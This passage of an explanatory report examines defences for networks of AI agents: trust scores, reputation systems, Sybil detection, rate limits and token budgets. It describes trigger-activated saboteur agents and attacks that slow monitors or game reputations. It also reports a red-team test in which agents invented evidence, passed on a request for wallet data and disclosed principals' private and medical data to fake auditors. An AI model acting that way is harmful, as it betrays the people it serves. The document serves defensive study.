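The closest thing to a direct comparison is a test by Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*. They studied teams of programming agents in which some members behaved well until a trigger made them attack. Their system keeps a count of each agent's safe acts, α, and a more heavily weighted count of its unsafe ones, β. Its trust in the agent is

α/(α + β).

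When trust falls below about 0.3, the system isolates the agent and puts a copy with a clean memory in its place.

Suppose each unsafe act counts ten times as much as a safe one. An agent with 20 safe acts would stay on the team after four unsafe ones, with a trust score of 20/60 = 0.33, and lose its place after the fifth. A newcomer with two safe acts would lose its place after the first unsafe one. This rule lets an established agent make occasional mistakes without losing its place, but it also gives an attacker a reason to build a good record.

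Li and colleagues criticise existing defences for blocking agents permanently after one flag. Their own system, DynaTrust, excludes agents gradually. It stopped 41.7% more attacks than AgentShield, an earlier defence, and flagged fewer harmless tasks. But the two systems also differ in who judges a message and how they combine the votes, so the comparison doesn't show that gradual exclusion made the difference. The researchers got better evidence by changing just one part of DynaTrust. Taking an agent's history into account reduced false positives modestly, by about 2 to 8%.

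Gradual exclusion leaves an attacker in place for longer. *DART* (2026) describes a simulation in which a reputation system took until rounds 32, 41 and 50 to remove three saboteurs, and the team's success rate fell to 87.6% during the attack. The damage would probably have been worse if the system had not also intercepted almost all of the corrupted work. DynaTrust likewise blocks a harmful instruction immediately, whatever it decides about the sender. It makes sense to decide separately whether to block a message and whether to exclude its sender, because a wrongful exclusion loses all of the sender's later messages as well.

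### What checking costs

Checks take time and money, and an attacker can exploit this. The phrase rules in Gosmar and Dahl's test took less than a tenth of a millisecond per message, but Gemma averaged 9.5 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, 1,000 messages take more than two and a half hours. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can make a monitor built on a language model produce 13 to 63 times as much text as usual and slow an agent by up to 148 times.

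If 1% of messages took 148 times as long to check as the rest, they would use 60% of the monitor's time and make the average check about two and a half times as long. A sender could therefore delay everyone else's messages even if the monitor caught every attack.

A time limit on each check caps the work but leaves the agent with some messages that are only partly checked. If the agent reads them anyway, attackers can get messages through by making them slow to check. If it discards them, it loses honest messages that are merely long or complicated. When the messages aren't urgent, holding them for a later check avoids both mistakes. The monitor can also limit how much checking time each sender uses, so that an attacker mostly delays its own messages, unless it can spread them over many accounts.

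Simple rules can replace some of the slower checks by a model such as Gemma. Gosmar and Dahl used the two most precise of their four rules to flag messages and sent only the rest to Gemma. This was exactly as accurate as using Gemma alone, and 89 of the 1,000 messages no longer needed the slow check. An agent can save more by skipping the check when the result wouldn't change its response. If 1% of messages are bad and the agent must be 50% sure a message is bad before it stops responding, it would answer whether or not Gemma flagged the message.

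## What does a reputation system add, and how is it gamed?

An agent that judges strangers by a base rate gives them all the same starting probability of being bad. A reputation system collects reports about each agent's past dealings, so others can tell strangers apart. It also lets agents learn from dealings they weren't part of. In a market of 1,000 buyers that remember only their own purchases, a dishonest seller can cheat every buyer once. If the first victim's report reaches the other 999, they can all refuse to buy.

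*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this difference with a helping game like the one used earlier to compare reputation norms, except that no two agents meet twice. The helper loses *c* and the recipient gains a larger benefit, *b*. Both then switch roles and move on to new partners, so an agent that has just been asked for help will need it in the next round.

If only the pair knows what happened, nobody else can reward help or punish a refusal, and selfish agents never help. Now suppose each recipient truthfully reports what its partner did, and agents never help anyone who has a refusal on record. Let γ be the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now. An agent that always helps can expect

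−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ²).

An agent that refuses to help saves *c* but never gets help again, so its total is zero. Helping therefore does at least as well as refusing if γ is at least *c*/*b*. If help costs $1 and is worth $3, γ has to be at least one third.

Reports don't guarantee this outcome, because agents may all ignore them. They also stop working when agents know which round is the last. No agent has a reason to help in that round, so none has a reason to protect its reputation in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

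### A simple score

An agent can't read hundreds of reports before every purchase, so it needs a summary. One simple score is

(good + 1)/(good + bad + 2),

where "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad reports. A newcomer scores 0.5. One good report raises the score to 0.67, eight raise it to 0.9, and 98 raise it to 0.99.

A long record makes this score slow to react. A seller with 98 good reports would have to cheat 99 buyers before its score fell below 0.5. To prevent this, the system can let older reports fade, for example by multiplying both counts by 0.9 before it adds each new report. The good count then levels off at 10 and the score at 0.92, and seven bad reports in a row bring the score below 0.5.

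Fading also makes it easier for a seller to recover from bad conduct. After those seven bad reports, 13 honest deals bring the seller's score back to 0.8. A seller that cheats in every fifth deal never falls below 0.71. Faster fading would reveal a change in conduct sooner, but it would also give more weight to a single mistaken report. If the counts halve with each new report, one bad report lowers a seller with a perfect record from 0.75 to 0.5, which is a newcomer's score.

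### Weighting raters by their own standing

The simple score counts every rater equally, including those that lie. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* proposes giving more weight to raters that are themselves trusted. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed the algorithm for file-sharing networks, where some computers were answering requests with fake files.

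Each agent subtracts its bad experiences with every other agent from its good ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides the results by their total, so that its trust in others adds up to 1. This step prevents a rater from gaining influence by handing out higher marks. An agent's overall score is

*t*ᵢ = (1 − *a*)(*c*₁ᵢ*t*₁ + … + *c*ₙᵢ*t*ₙ) + *ap*ᵢ.

Here *c*₁ᵢ is the share of agent 1's trust that goes to agent *i*, and *t*₁ is agent 1's score. The last term gives extra trust to a few agents that the designers vouch for in advance. Agent *i*'s share of this extra trust is *p*ᵢ, and *a* sets how much it counts. Since the scores depend on one another, a program starts with guessed scores and recalculates them until they stop changing. In a simulated network of 1,000 computers, this took fewer than ten rounds.

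Suppose Hazel and Rowan are honest agents, and Briar and Thorn have agreed to praise each other. Hazel places all its trust in Rowan. Rowan places 80% of its trust in Hazel and 20% in Briar, because Briar once did a good job for Rowan. Briar and Thorn trust only each other. If *a* is zero, a little of Rowan's trust goes to Briar in every round and none comes back, so Briar and Thorn eventually hold all the trust in the system.

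If the designers vouch for Hazel and set *a* to 0.2, the scores settle at 0.41 for Hazel, 0.33 for Rowan, 0.15 for Briar and 0.12 for Thorn. The colluders now hold 26% of the trust instead of all of it. But they would hold only 7% if they had rated nobody, so praising each other still increases their share. Thorn has a positive score even though it has done nothing for an honest agent.

In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust greatly reduced fake downloads even when up to 70% of the computers colluded against it. They stress that this result depends on the vouched-for agents, none of which can belong to a colluding group. A company that runs a marketplace could choose those agents. In an open environment, it is unclear who would choose them or why everyone else should accept the choice.

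### Experiments with language-model agents

Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models would use public reports as their theory predicts. In their system, ALIGN, the recipient writes a public comment after each decision in one of five tones, from approving to critical. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own long-term return. The table shows how often agents helped in a game with no fixed end.

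| Model | Without public comments | With public comments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the results for the three models at the bottom varied a lot between runs. But every model helped far more often when others could hear about its conduct. The models Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly refused to help when the game had a known end, even with comments. This suggests they helped for the sake of their reputations, and that such agents may stop cooperating when they are about to leave.

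These results look much better than CoopEval's, where seeing a partner's record did little to increase cooperation. One possible reason is that CoopEval's agents saw only lists of past moves. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the comments with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they also told agents what the numbers meant. Even then, several models did worse than with comments. A comment can explain that a refusal was wrong, which agents reading a bare record have to work out for themselves. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this explanation is uncertain.

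*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests RepuNet, a system that combines scores with a choice of partners. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner and scores it from −1 to 1, then decides whether to keep the partner as a contact and whether to gossip about it. The researchers ran 20 GPT-4o mini agents through a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered.

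| Share of agents cooperating at the end | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| No reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

With the full system, cooperators formed clusters and cut off agents with low scores. Gossip added only two to four points, probably because 20 agents soon get to know one another directly. Gossip should matter more in a large marketplace, where most sellers are strangers to most buyers. The researchers also made some agents prosocial from the start, which gave cooperation a start it may not get among purely selfish agents.

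The simulation in *DART* tested whether a reputation system can find saboteurs in a working team, which neither experiment did. The team had 19 honest agents and three saboteurs. From round 30, one saboteur corrupted all of its work, another corrupted 70% and the third 60%. The system had removed all three by round 50 and never removed an honest agent.

The saboteurs were easy opponents, though, because they corrupted fixed shares of their work and took no account of how the system detected them. The system removed an agent when its misconduct score, averaged over its last five tasks, reached 0.65 out of 1. An agent whose other work was clean would reach that score only if it corrupted at least four of the five tasks. The two part-time saboteurs reached it through chance runs of corrupt tasks, and a saboteur that avoided such runs could have stayed indefinitely. *DART* acknowledges that it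 did not test saboteurs that adapt.

A stricter threshold would catch some of these agents but also harm honest ones. In separate simulations, a threshold of 0.35 shortened detection to about seven rounds but led the system to quarantine 13.2% of honest agents. The system also checked every piece of work for errors, which is much harder with opinions on a forum or promises from a seller.

### False praise and slander

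Praise takes little effort, and agents seem to give it readily. Ren and colleagues classified about 90% of their agents' gossip as positive, and the agents that others talked about most had the best reputations. If reporters rarely criticise anyone, a dishonest agent's record can look much like an honest one's.

People have the same bias for a different reason. Friedman and Resnick (2001) note in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that eBay users hesitated to leave negative feedback because they feared getting some in return. After one purchase went wrong, the seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the price and asked them not to post a negative comment, so other buyers didn't learn about the problem. A site can reduce the fear of retaliation by hiding both sides' reports until each has submitted one.

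Slander harms honest agents directly, because others then refuse to deal with them. Zhu and colleagues added two colluding agents that praised each other, falsely criticised everyone else and never helped. With most of the models, the regular agents still earned more than the colluders. The regular agents compared the public comments with their own experience and gradually stopped helping the two. Slander probably works best on newcomers, who have no experience to compare it with.

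EigenTrust limits slander by never letting a rater's trust in anyone fall below zero. A liar can withhold its own trust from an honest agent but can't cancel other raters' trust in that agent. The same rule weakens honest warnings, because a rater gives a score of zero both to an agent that has cheated it ten times and to one it has never met.

### One large betrayal

A seller can also earn a good reputation honestly and then use it to cheat on one large deal. If it completes 98 sales of $20 each and then keeps a buyer's $2,000, the simple score falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, because the $2,000 loss counts as just one bad report among 99.

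The system could weight each deal by its value instead. If $20 is one unit, the large sale adds 100 bad units to 98 good ones, and the score drops to 99/200, or about 0.5. The lower score warns later buyers, but it doesn't help the buyer that lost $2,000 or deter a seller that plans to leave or change its name afterwards.

A buyer is better protected if it treats a record of $20 sales as evidence only about sales of about that size. The seller had never made a $2,000 sale, so its record shows little about what it would do with that much money. The buyer can look for earlier deals close to that size.

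### Sybil identities in a public registry

One party with many accounts can produce as many good ratings as it wants. The best data on how often this happens among agents come from ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and recording feedback about them on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single organisation controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers ERC-8004 records on three blockchains from the launch in late January until 13 May 2026, by which time they included 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

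Most of the registrations were placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

To find Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues traced the first money each reviewer's account received and flagged reviewers whose funds led back to the same account.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
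| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

A shared source of money doesn't prove that one party controls the accounts, because unrelated people may have got their first funds from the same exchange. So some flagged reviewers may be honest. But the researchers also found large groups of reviewers that moved from agent to agent, leaving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

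Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The researchers did not establish whether anyone lost money as a result.

The registry's main defence is a rule that owners can't rate their own agents, which an owner can get around with a second account. Reviewers don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent, and between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. The registry's own summary is a plain average with almost no limit on individual values, so one extremely low rating could cancel more than 1,500 excellent ones. The ratings also aren't comparable, since some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5, others used 0 to 100, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars.

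ERC-8004's designers intended other services to filter and interpret the ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found that the layer of services needed to judge reviewers does not yet exist. The standard also provides for independent checks of agents' work, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left them out because there was hardly any data on them.

A median would stop one extreme rating from deciding the result, and a cap would stop one reviewer from counting 1,181 times. Neither helps much if the reviewer can open more accounts. Xiong and colleagues suggest capping the combined influence of accounts that share a funder, and asking for proof that the reviewer paid the agent. But only about 0.6% of the ratings on Base currently have that proof, so counting only those would leave roughly 700 ratings for 28,592 rated agents.

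EigenTrust handles extra accounts better than an average does. In the earlier example, Briar and Thorn held 26% of the trust. If they added 100 accounts that trusted only one another, the whole group would still hold 26%, because all its trust comes from Rowan and adding accounts doesn't change how much Rowan gives. To gain more, the group would have to win over other honest agents. An honest agent that hasn't worked with any trusted agent faces the same obstacle.

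### Discarding a bad name

If an agent can register again for free, it can escape a bad record by starting a new one. Under the simple score, an agent gains by doing this whenever its score is below the newcomer's 0.5. Giving newcomers a lower score reduces that gain, but it also lowers the score of honest newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick prove that a community can't avoid most of this loss. In their model, agents meet random partners and can see a partner's full history under its current name. Partners each earn 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 2 and its partner earns −1.

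When names are permanent, the community can punish a cheat for one round. The cheat gains 1 point by cheating, then loses 2 in the next round because it gets −1 instead of 1. This deters cheating if an agent has at least an even chance of still being there in the next round. If agents can change names at will, the cheat returns as a newcomer, its next partner cooperates, and it loses nothing.

A community can restore the penalty by making every newcomer "pay dues". Established agents cheat each newcomer in its first round, and newcomers accept this because they will be treated better later. A cheat who changes names then loses the same 2 points. But honest newcomers are cheated too. If a tenth of the agents are new in each round, 18% of pairs contain one newcomer and one established agent. Each of these pairs earns 1 point in total instead of 2, so the community loses 9% of what it could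 earn.

A community could try to be fairer to newcomers by distrusting them only when an established agent misbehaved in the previous round, since the cheat may have returned under a new name. This works in theory if nobody ever makes a mistake. In a community of 1,000 agents that each slip up 1% of the time, however, about ten misbehave in a typical round, so the community would almost always distrust newcomers. Friedman and Resnick show that when mistakes happen and agents can freely change names, no stable arrangement in a large community allows substantially more cooperation than dues do.

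This suspicion can damage a community even after the offender has gone. Friedman and Resnick describe a girl who spent months under false pretences in an online support group for parents of premature babies. Afterwards, many members stopped posting. The group began checking that members were parents of premature babies, and the atmosphere put some newcomers off.

The purchasing agent from earlier would also impose dues. With $2 to gain and $18 to lose, it should pay in advance only if a seller is at least 90% likely to be honest. If it treats the simple score as that probability, a new restaurant needs eight good reports before the agent will pay in advance, and the restaurant can't get reports without customers. The restaurant could accept payment on delivery until it has them, which costs it something but wastes less than having buyers refuse it altogether.

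A bad agent may also be able to take over somebody else's good reputation. ERC-8004 identities are tokens that owners can transfer, and ratings belong to the identity rather than its owner, so a buyer should check whether an identity has recently changed owners. Friedman and Resnick also discuss making identities costly or limiting each person to one, which would let a community be kinder to newcomers.

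### A test on a live platform

Attackers can combine these methods, and Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers did so on an internal platform. The platform had more than 100 agents, which ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. Each acted for a person and became active every few minutes. The agents could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and transfer money. By the time of the test, they had been interacting for weeks.

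The platform had several guardrails. Agents voted posts and comments up or down, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. Agents also had to wait 30 minutes between posts, and the platform limited how often they could use tools.

In one test, the researchers manipulated an agent into posting a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few other agents to support it. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, with 108 of the comments coming from the accuser. Some agents invented evidence, claiming for instance that the accused had been looking for ways to get access permissions. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more down-votes than up-votes.

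The votes made a false claim more visible and lowered the standing of the agent that questioned it. On a platform where a low score means losing tools, agents have a reason to keep such doubts to themselves. The attacker risked nothing, because it never posted and the accusation appeared under another agent's name. The 30-minute delay did little to stop the argument. At one comment every half hour, the accuser's 108 comments would have taken more than two days, so the delay may not have applied to comments.

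In another test, the researchers registered three accounts with official-sounding names. All three contacted the same agents about an invented audit, and each said the other two could confirm it. Many agents complied. One described its private conversations with five partners, and another added text from the attacker to its own permanent instructions. These agents did look for confirmation, but only from accounts the attacker controlled. Others refused, and one remarked that "a chorus is not a credential". An agent can avoid being fooled this way by checking with a source it finds itself, such as a contact it had before the first message arrived.

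The researchers also messaged one agent, asking for its principal's private wallet data and telling it to pass the request on. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and all of them disclosed the data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls at the principals' expense. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits, which capped the cost but came too late to prevent the disclosures. Reputation offered no protection because each agent received the request from a peer that had done nothing wrong before.

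A fourth test used an honest agent as a go-between. The researchers told it to welcome another agent and report back on how that agent was set up. It wrote its own friendly questions and obtained details of a person's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. To the agent that answered, the go-between seemed to be just a helpful colleague. A score for the sender can't show who started a request, so Microsoft Research recommends that platforms record how messages travel between agents.

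A few agents became more cautious without being specifically told to. One began posting regular warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later used its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Some new agents picked up these norms before anyone had tried to attack them.

Microsoft Research doesn't report how often agents refused before and after the statement appeared, so the size of the effect is unknown. The norms also spread through the same votes and comments that had spread the false accusation. An agent that adopts whatever its peers endorse will pick up slander along with good advice unless it checks the reasons behind each.

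## What do rate limits, entry costs and identity checks achieve?

Reputation systems do little to stop an agent that acts before anyone has rated it. A platform can instead limit how much each account can do, charge for messages, or restrict who may join.

A common way to limit messages is the token bucket. Each account has a store of permits, or tokens, which works as follows:

1. The bucket starts full, for example with 10 permits.
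2. Each message uses up one permit.
3. The platform adds a permit every two minutes, unless the bucket already holds 10.
4. When the bucket is empty, the platform rejects further messages or holds them until the next permit arrives.

A rate limit can let an account save up an allowance of 10 messages and regain one every two minutes. An agent that has been quiet for a while can then answer ten questions at once, but one that tries to publish 5,000 posts in a minute gets only 10 or 11 through in that minute. In *t* minutes an account can send at most 10 + *t*/2 messages, which is 40 in the first hour and 730 in the first day. A simpler rule, such as 30 messages per clock hour, would let an account send 30 at 1:59 and another 30 at 2:00.

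A rate limit caps the waste from unwanted messages without anyone having to work out why an account is sending so many. If each unwanted message wastes 50 cents of other agents' reading, an account limited to 730 messages in its first day can waste at most $365 that day, whether its operator is a spammer, an attacker has hijacked it, or it is stuck in a loop. But a rate limit doesn't stop a single message that steals a password.

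Honest agents can also post in bursts. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes eudaemon_0, a Moltbook agent that wrote mostly about trust between agents and posted 6,224 comments over eleven days. Nearly half came less than five seconds after the previous one, but the average was one every two and a half minutes. A token bucket that allows one more comment every two minutes could therefore handle the total. However, many comments would be delayed if the system queued them, or lost if it rejected them.

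### A limit is worth what an account costs

If a platform allows *L* messages per account, someone with *k* accounts can send *kL*. If each account costs *a* and sends *M* messages before the platform bans it, the limit adds *a*/*M* to *c*, the cost of a message in the earlier formula for a spammer's profit, so it adds nothing when accounts are free.

The earlier spammer pays a tenth of a cent per message and gets a reply worth $2 from one reader in 500, so each message brings in 0.4 cents on average. If an account costs $1 and can send 730 messages in the one day it lasts, the account adds only 0.14 cents to the cost of each message, and spamming is still profitable. If new accounts can send only 10 messages on their first day, the account adds 10 cents per message and the spammer loses money. The same limit means an honest newcomer can reach only ten buyers on its first day.

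Harmful posts were common on Moltbook, where accounts cost almost nothing. In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) analysed 228,684 posts that about 39,500 agents published there between 28 January and 13 February. A language model classed 18.28% of the posts as harmful. Of all posts, 12.88% were manipulative (for example, claiming false authority or urgency), 3.7% were toxic, and 1.48% were malicious (for example, scams and attempts to steal passwords). The figure for manipulation is the least certain, because human reviewers disagreed with the model most often in that category. A security expert checked the malicious posts by hand.

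Two accounts, probably run by the same operator, published 7,179 posts in two campaigns on 31 January. One campaign, with a slogan offering "Karma for Karma", reached 4,999 posts in one minute. The other, which used fake system instructions to up-vote posts and follow accounts, reached 1,018 posts in its busiest minute. The token bucket above would have limited each account to 10 or 11 posts in each of those minutes. The operator would have needed about 500 accounts to publish 5,000 posts in one minute.

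An owner could easily have got around Moltbook's per-agent posting limit by registering more agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company found the site's database open to anyone at the end of January. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Nothing limited how fast somebody could register agents, and people could post as agents with a short script. If Moltbook had applied its posting limit to each owner instead of each agent, the maximum total volume of posts would have been 88 times smaller.

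The database also contained the login keys for every agent, so an attacker could have posted from existing accounts instead of registering new ones. Entry costs and identity checks don't protect a platform if outsiders can take over accounts that have already met those requirements. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz's report.

### A puzzle for every post

Both campaigns came before Moltbook required agents to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is supposed to separate people from programs. Moltbook's version is meant to keep out people and simple scripts. According to the agent instructions in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent receives an arithmetic problem written in words, with stray symbols scattered through it, and has five minutes to return the answer to two decimal places. An account that fails ten times loses access.

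According to 10a Labs, a person can solve the puzzle by hand, and a script can pass it to a language model. The puzzle in effect adds a small charge to each post. If a model solves it for a hundredth of a cent, 5,000 posts cost an extra 50 cents.

The puzzle's effect on the number of posts is hard to measure, partly because its start date is unclear. 10a Labs says it arrived in early February, but Zerhoudi and colleagues' account of the site's rules puts a puzzle for new posts a few weeks later. If 10a Labs is right, the puzzle was already in place on 11 and 12 February, when Zerhoudi and colleagues counted up to 148,897 posts a day. Daily posts halved after 1 March, when Moltbook also redesigned the instructions for when agents should check in. Cryptocurrency posts took up a larger share of the main submolt at about that time, so whatever reduced posting seems to have discouraged other agents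 more than the promoters.

The puzzle also caught an agent that it was meant to admit. Moltbook briefly suspended eudaemon_0 for failing a check, then reinstated it.

*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that Moltbook also limits requests, to about 100 a minute, or 144,000 a day. A limit that high does more to protect the site's computers from overload than to protect its readers from spam.

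Limits on registration can be just as generous. The social network Bluesky lets one internet address create up to 100 accounts every five minutes, or 28,800 a day. A much lower figure could lock out honest people, because everyone in an office or on a mobile network may share an address. (Bluesky may have other checks that stop bulk registration sooner.)

### Five ways to raise the price

A rate limit on each account does little if new accounts are cheap, so a platform may want to raise the price of an account or charge for each message. The table compares five methods.

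| Method | Who pays | What a rich attacker can do | What an honest newcomer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-work | Every sender, in computing time | Rent or hijack more computers | Time, especially on a slow device |
| Postage | Every sender, in money | Pay, if the expected gain is larger | Money, before it has earned any |
| Returnable deposit | Mainly senders of unwanted messages | Pay, as with postage | The use of its money, and all of it if the receiver is mistaken or greedy |
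| Vouching | Existing members, in time and reputation | Bribe or deceive a member | Access, until a member knows it |
| Identity tied to a principal | The principal, in privacy; the platform, in checking | Pay people to lend their names | Anonymity, or access if its principal has no accepted documents |

A charge deters senders whose messages earn them less than the charge, so it works best against bulk messages. The spammer in the earlier example makes 0.3 cents per message, while an honest seller that spends 5 cents on each offer and gets a reply worth $5 from a third of its readers makes $1.62 per message. Any charge between those amounts stops the spammer and still leaves the seller a profit. But a swindler that chooses its targets well and takes $18 from one in twenty earns 90 cents per message, so a charge of 50 cents would not stop it.

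Dwork and Naor proposed proof-of-work for email in 1992. In a common version, the sender's computer tries numbers until a scrambling function, applied to the message and the number together, gives a result starting with 20 binary zeros. This takes about a million attempts on average, but the receiver can check the answer with one calculation. Each additional zero doubles the sender's work.

If a sender must solve a ten-second puzzle for each message, one computer can send 8,640 messages a day. An attacker with 10,000 hijacked computers can send 86 million, and the computers' owners pay for the electricity. Laurie and Clayton concluded in 2004 that a puzzle hard enough to deter email spammers would also stop many legitimate senders.

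Postage wastes less, because the platform or the receiver gets the money. A cent per message would make the example spammer unprofitable, but it would also discourage messages that benefit only the receiver. For example, an agent that notices a faulty test gains nothing by warning 20 others individually, and it would have to pay 20 cents to do so.

Senders can be required to put down a deposit with each message, which the receiver returns or keeps after reading it. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash analysed this idea in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006). Suppose an honest seller and a spammer each deposit 5 cents per message, and receivers return nine in ten of the seller's deposits but keep nearly all of the spammer's. The seller then loses half a cent per message on average, and the spammer loses almost 5 cents. To deter the spammer as strongly with postage, both would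 have to be charged about 5 cents per message.

Loder and colleagues show that a deposit can do better than a perfect filter. Suppose an advertisement is worth $1 to its sender and wastes 2 cents of the receiver's time. A perfect filter would block it. If the sender instead posts a 5-cent deposit, and the receiver reads the advertisement and keeps the deposit, the receiver gains 3 cents and the sender gains 95 cents.

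The weakness is that a receiver earns more in the short run by keeping every deposit. A receiver that wants to hear from good senders again has a reason to return their deposits, but a dishonest agent could advertise for offers just to collect the money. A 5-cent deposit also doesn't compensate the receiver for a successful prompt injection.

Vouching doesn't require money, but one bad decision can admit many agents. If every new member can vouch for three others, an attacker that tricks one member into vouching for it can bring in 363 more accounts in five rounds. The platform can respond by removing everyone who entered through the same member, or by penalising the member who vouched. Either response makes members more cautious about strangers, so honest newcomers without connections find it harder to get in.

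Tying each agent to a principal addresses the *kL* problem most directly, because the platform can give each person or company one limit however many agents it runs. It also removes much of the reason to distrust newcomers, as Friedman and Resnick argued about easily replaced pseudonyms. But the platform then has to keep records of who owns each agent, and these can leak. Moltbook asked users for little information, yet its database exposed 35,000 email addresses.

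### Limits inside an agent system

An agent's operator can limit how much the agent reads from each sender without waiting for the platform to act. In the lunch example, the manipulative seller raised its share of the purchasing agent's reading from 5% to about a third by making its five offers ten times as long. If the agent's software cuts every offer off at 500 words, the share returns to 5%. If the software also detects that all five names belong to one restaurant and gives them a single allowance, the share falls to about 1%.

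A total budget alone would make matters worse, because the longest messages could use it up before the agent reached the honest offers. The operator needs both a total budget and a limit per sender.

A second limit caps how many times agents can forward a message. Each message carries a counter that drops by one whenever an agent forwards it, and the software discards the message when the counter reaches zero. If every agent forwards a message to three new agents, a cap of four steps allows 120 deliveries, while a cap of ten allows 88,572. In Microsoft's test, a request for private data reached six agents and kept circulating. If each agent had passed it to one other, a cap of three steps would have kept it from reaching at least some of them.

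The counter has to carry over when an agent rewords a message. Agents often pass on a harmful message in their own words, and if the software treats the new text as a new message, the counter starts again. The safest rule is that anything an agent writes after reading a forwarded message inherits that message's counter, although this also stops some useful replies from being passed on.

A third kind of budget limits the work an agent does on a task, whoever caused it. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, designed such a system against attackers who plant text or errors in the results of an agent's tools to run up its bill. It works in four steps:

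1. Before the agent starts, trusted software divides the task into fixed subtasks. The agent can't add any, and it can't start one until the software has checked that the subtasks it depends on are finished.
2. Each subtask gets one budget, in tokens (here, the small units of text that models read and write). The amount is based on what similar tasks needed when nobody was attacking, plus a margin.
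3. Before every call to the model, the software sets aside the most that the call could use. It refuses the call if the budget can't cover that amount, and returns what the call doesn't use.
4. If a subtask runs out of budget or keeps repeating an error, the software stops it. The agent may try to recover with tokens from a separate reserve that all subtasks share and nothing can refill.

Suppose we estimate from normal runs that an agent needs 20,000 tokens, and add a 10% margin to set a budget of 22,000. If the agent has used 19,000 and the next call could need 4,000, the software refuses to make the call. Starting again or taking a new name doesn't give the agent another budget, so it can't get around the limit the way a forum user can by opening multiple accounts.

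The budgets barely reduced agents' performance or efficiency on ordinary tasks. Agents running Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of customer-service and similar tasks with or without the budgets, and used 0.2% more tokens with them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, success rose from 83% to 86% and token use fell by 1.4%. Results varied more within task types. For instance, Qwen's success on retail tasks dropped from 69% to 64%.

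The next table shows what happened to the Qwen agents under the strongest version of each attack. The agents without budgets had the same subtasks as those with budgets.

| Attack | Tokens used without budgets | Tokens used with budgets | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk text that the agent rereads at every step | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% without budgets, 43% with them |
| One extremely long tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower with budgets |
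| Repeated false error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% without budgets, 48% with them |

The budgets helped most against a single enormous result, cutting token use by 77%. They saved only 5% against false errors, which had used few extra tokens even in unprotected agents. Under the heaviest junk-text attack, they saved 22.5% of tokens, but the agents finished fewer tasks.

A hard limit can therefore help an attacker who wants to stop the work. Without the recovery reserve, agents completed 21 to 31% of tasks under attack, averaged over all strengths of each attack. With it, they completed 55 to 64% and used less than 40% of the reserve. Any operator that caps an agent's spending needs a plan for what the agent does when it reaches the cap.

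The defence suits a company whose software controls every call and can check results, such as whether a refund went through. It is harder to apply to an open-ended discussion, where nobody can list the subtasks beforehand. The budgets are also set per subtask, not per sender, so a manipulator's text still takes up tokens that the agent could have used for an honest sender's.

### Open-source projects that closed the door

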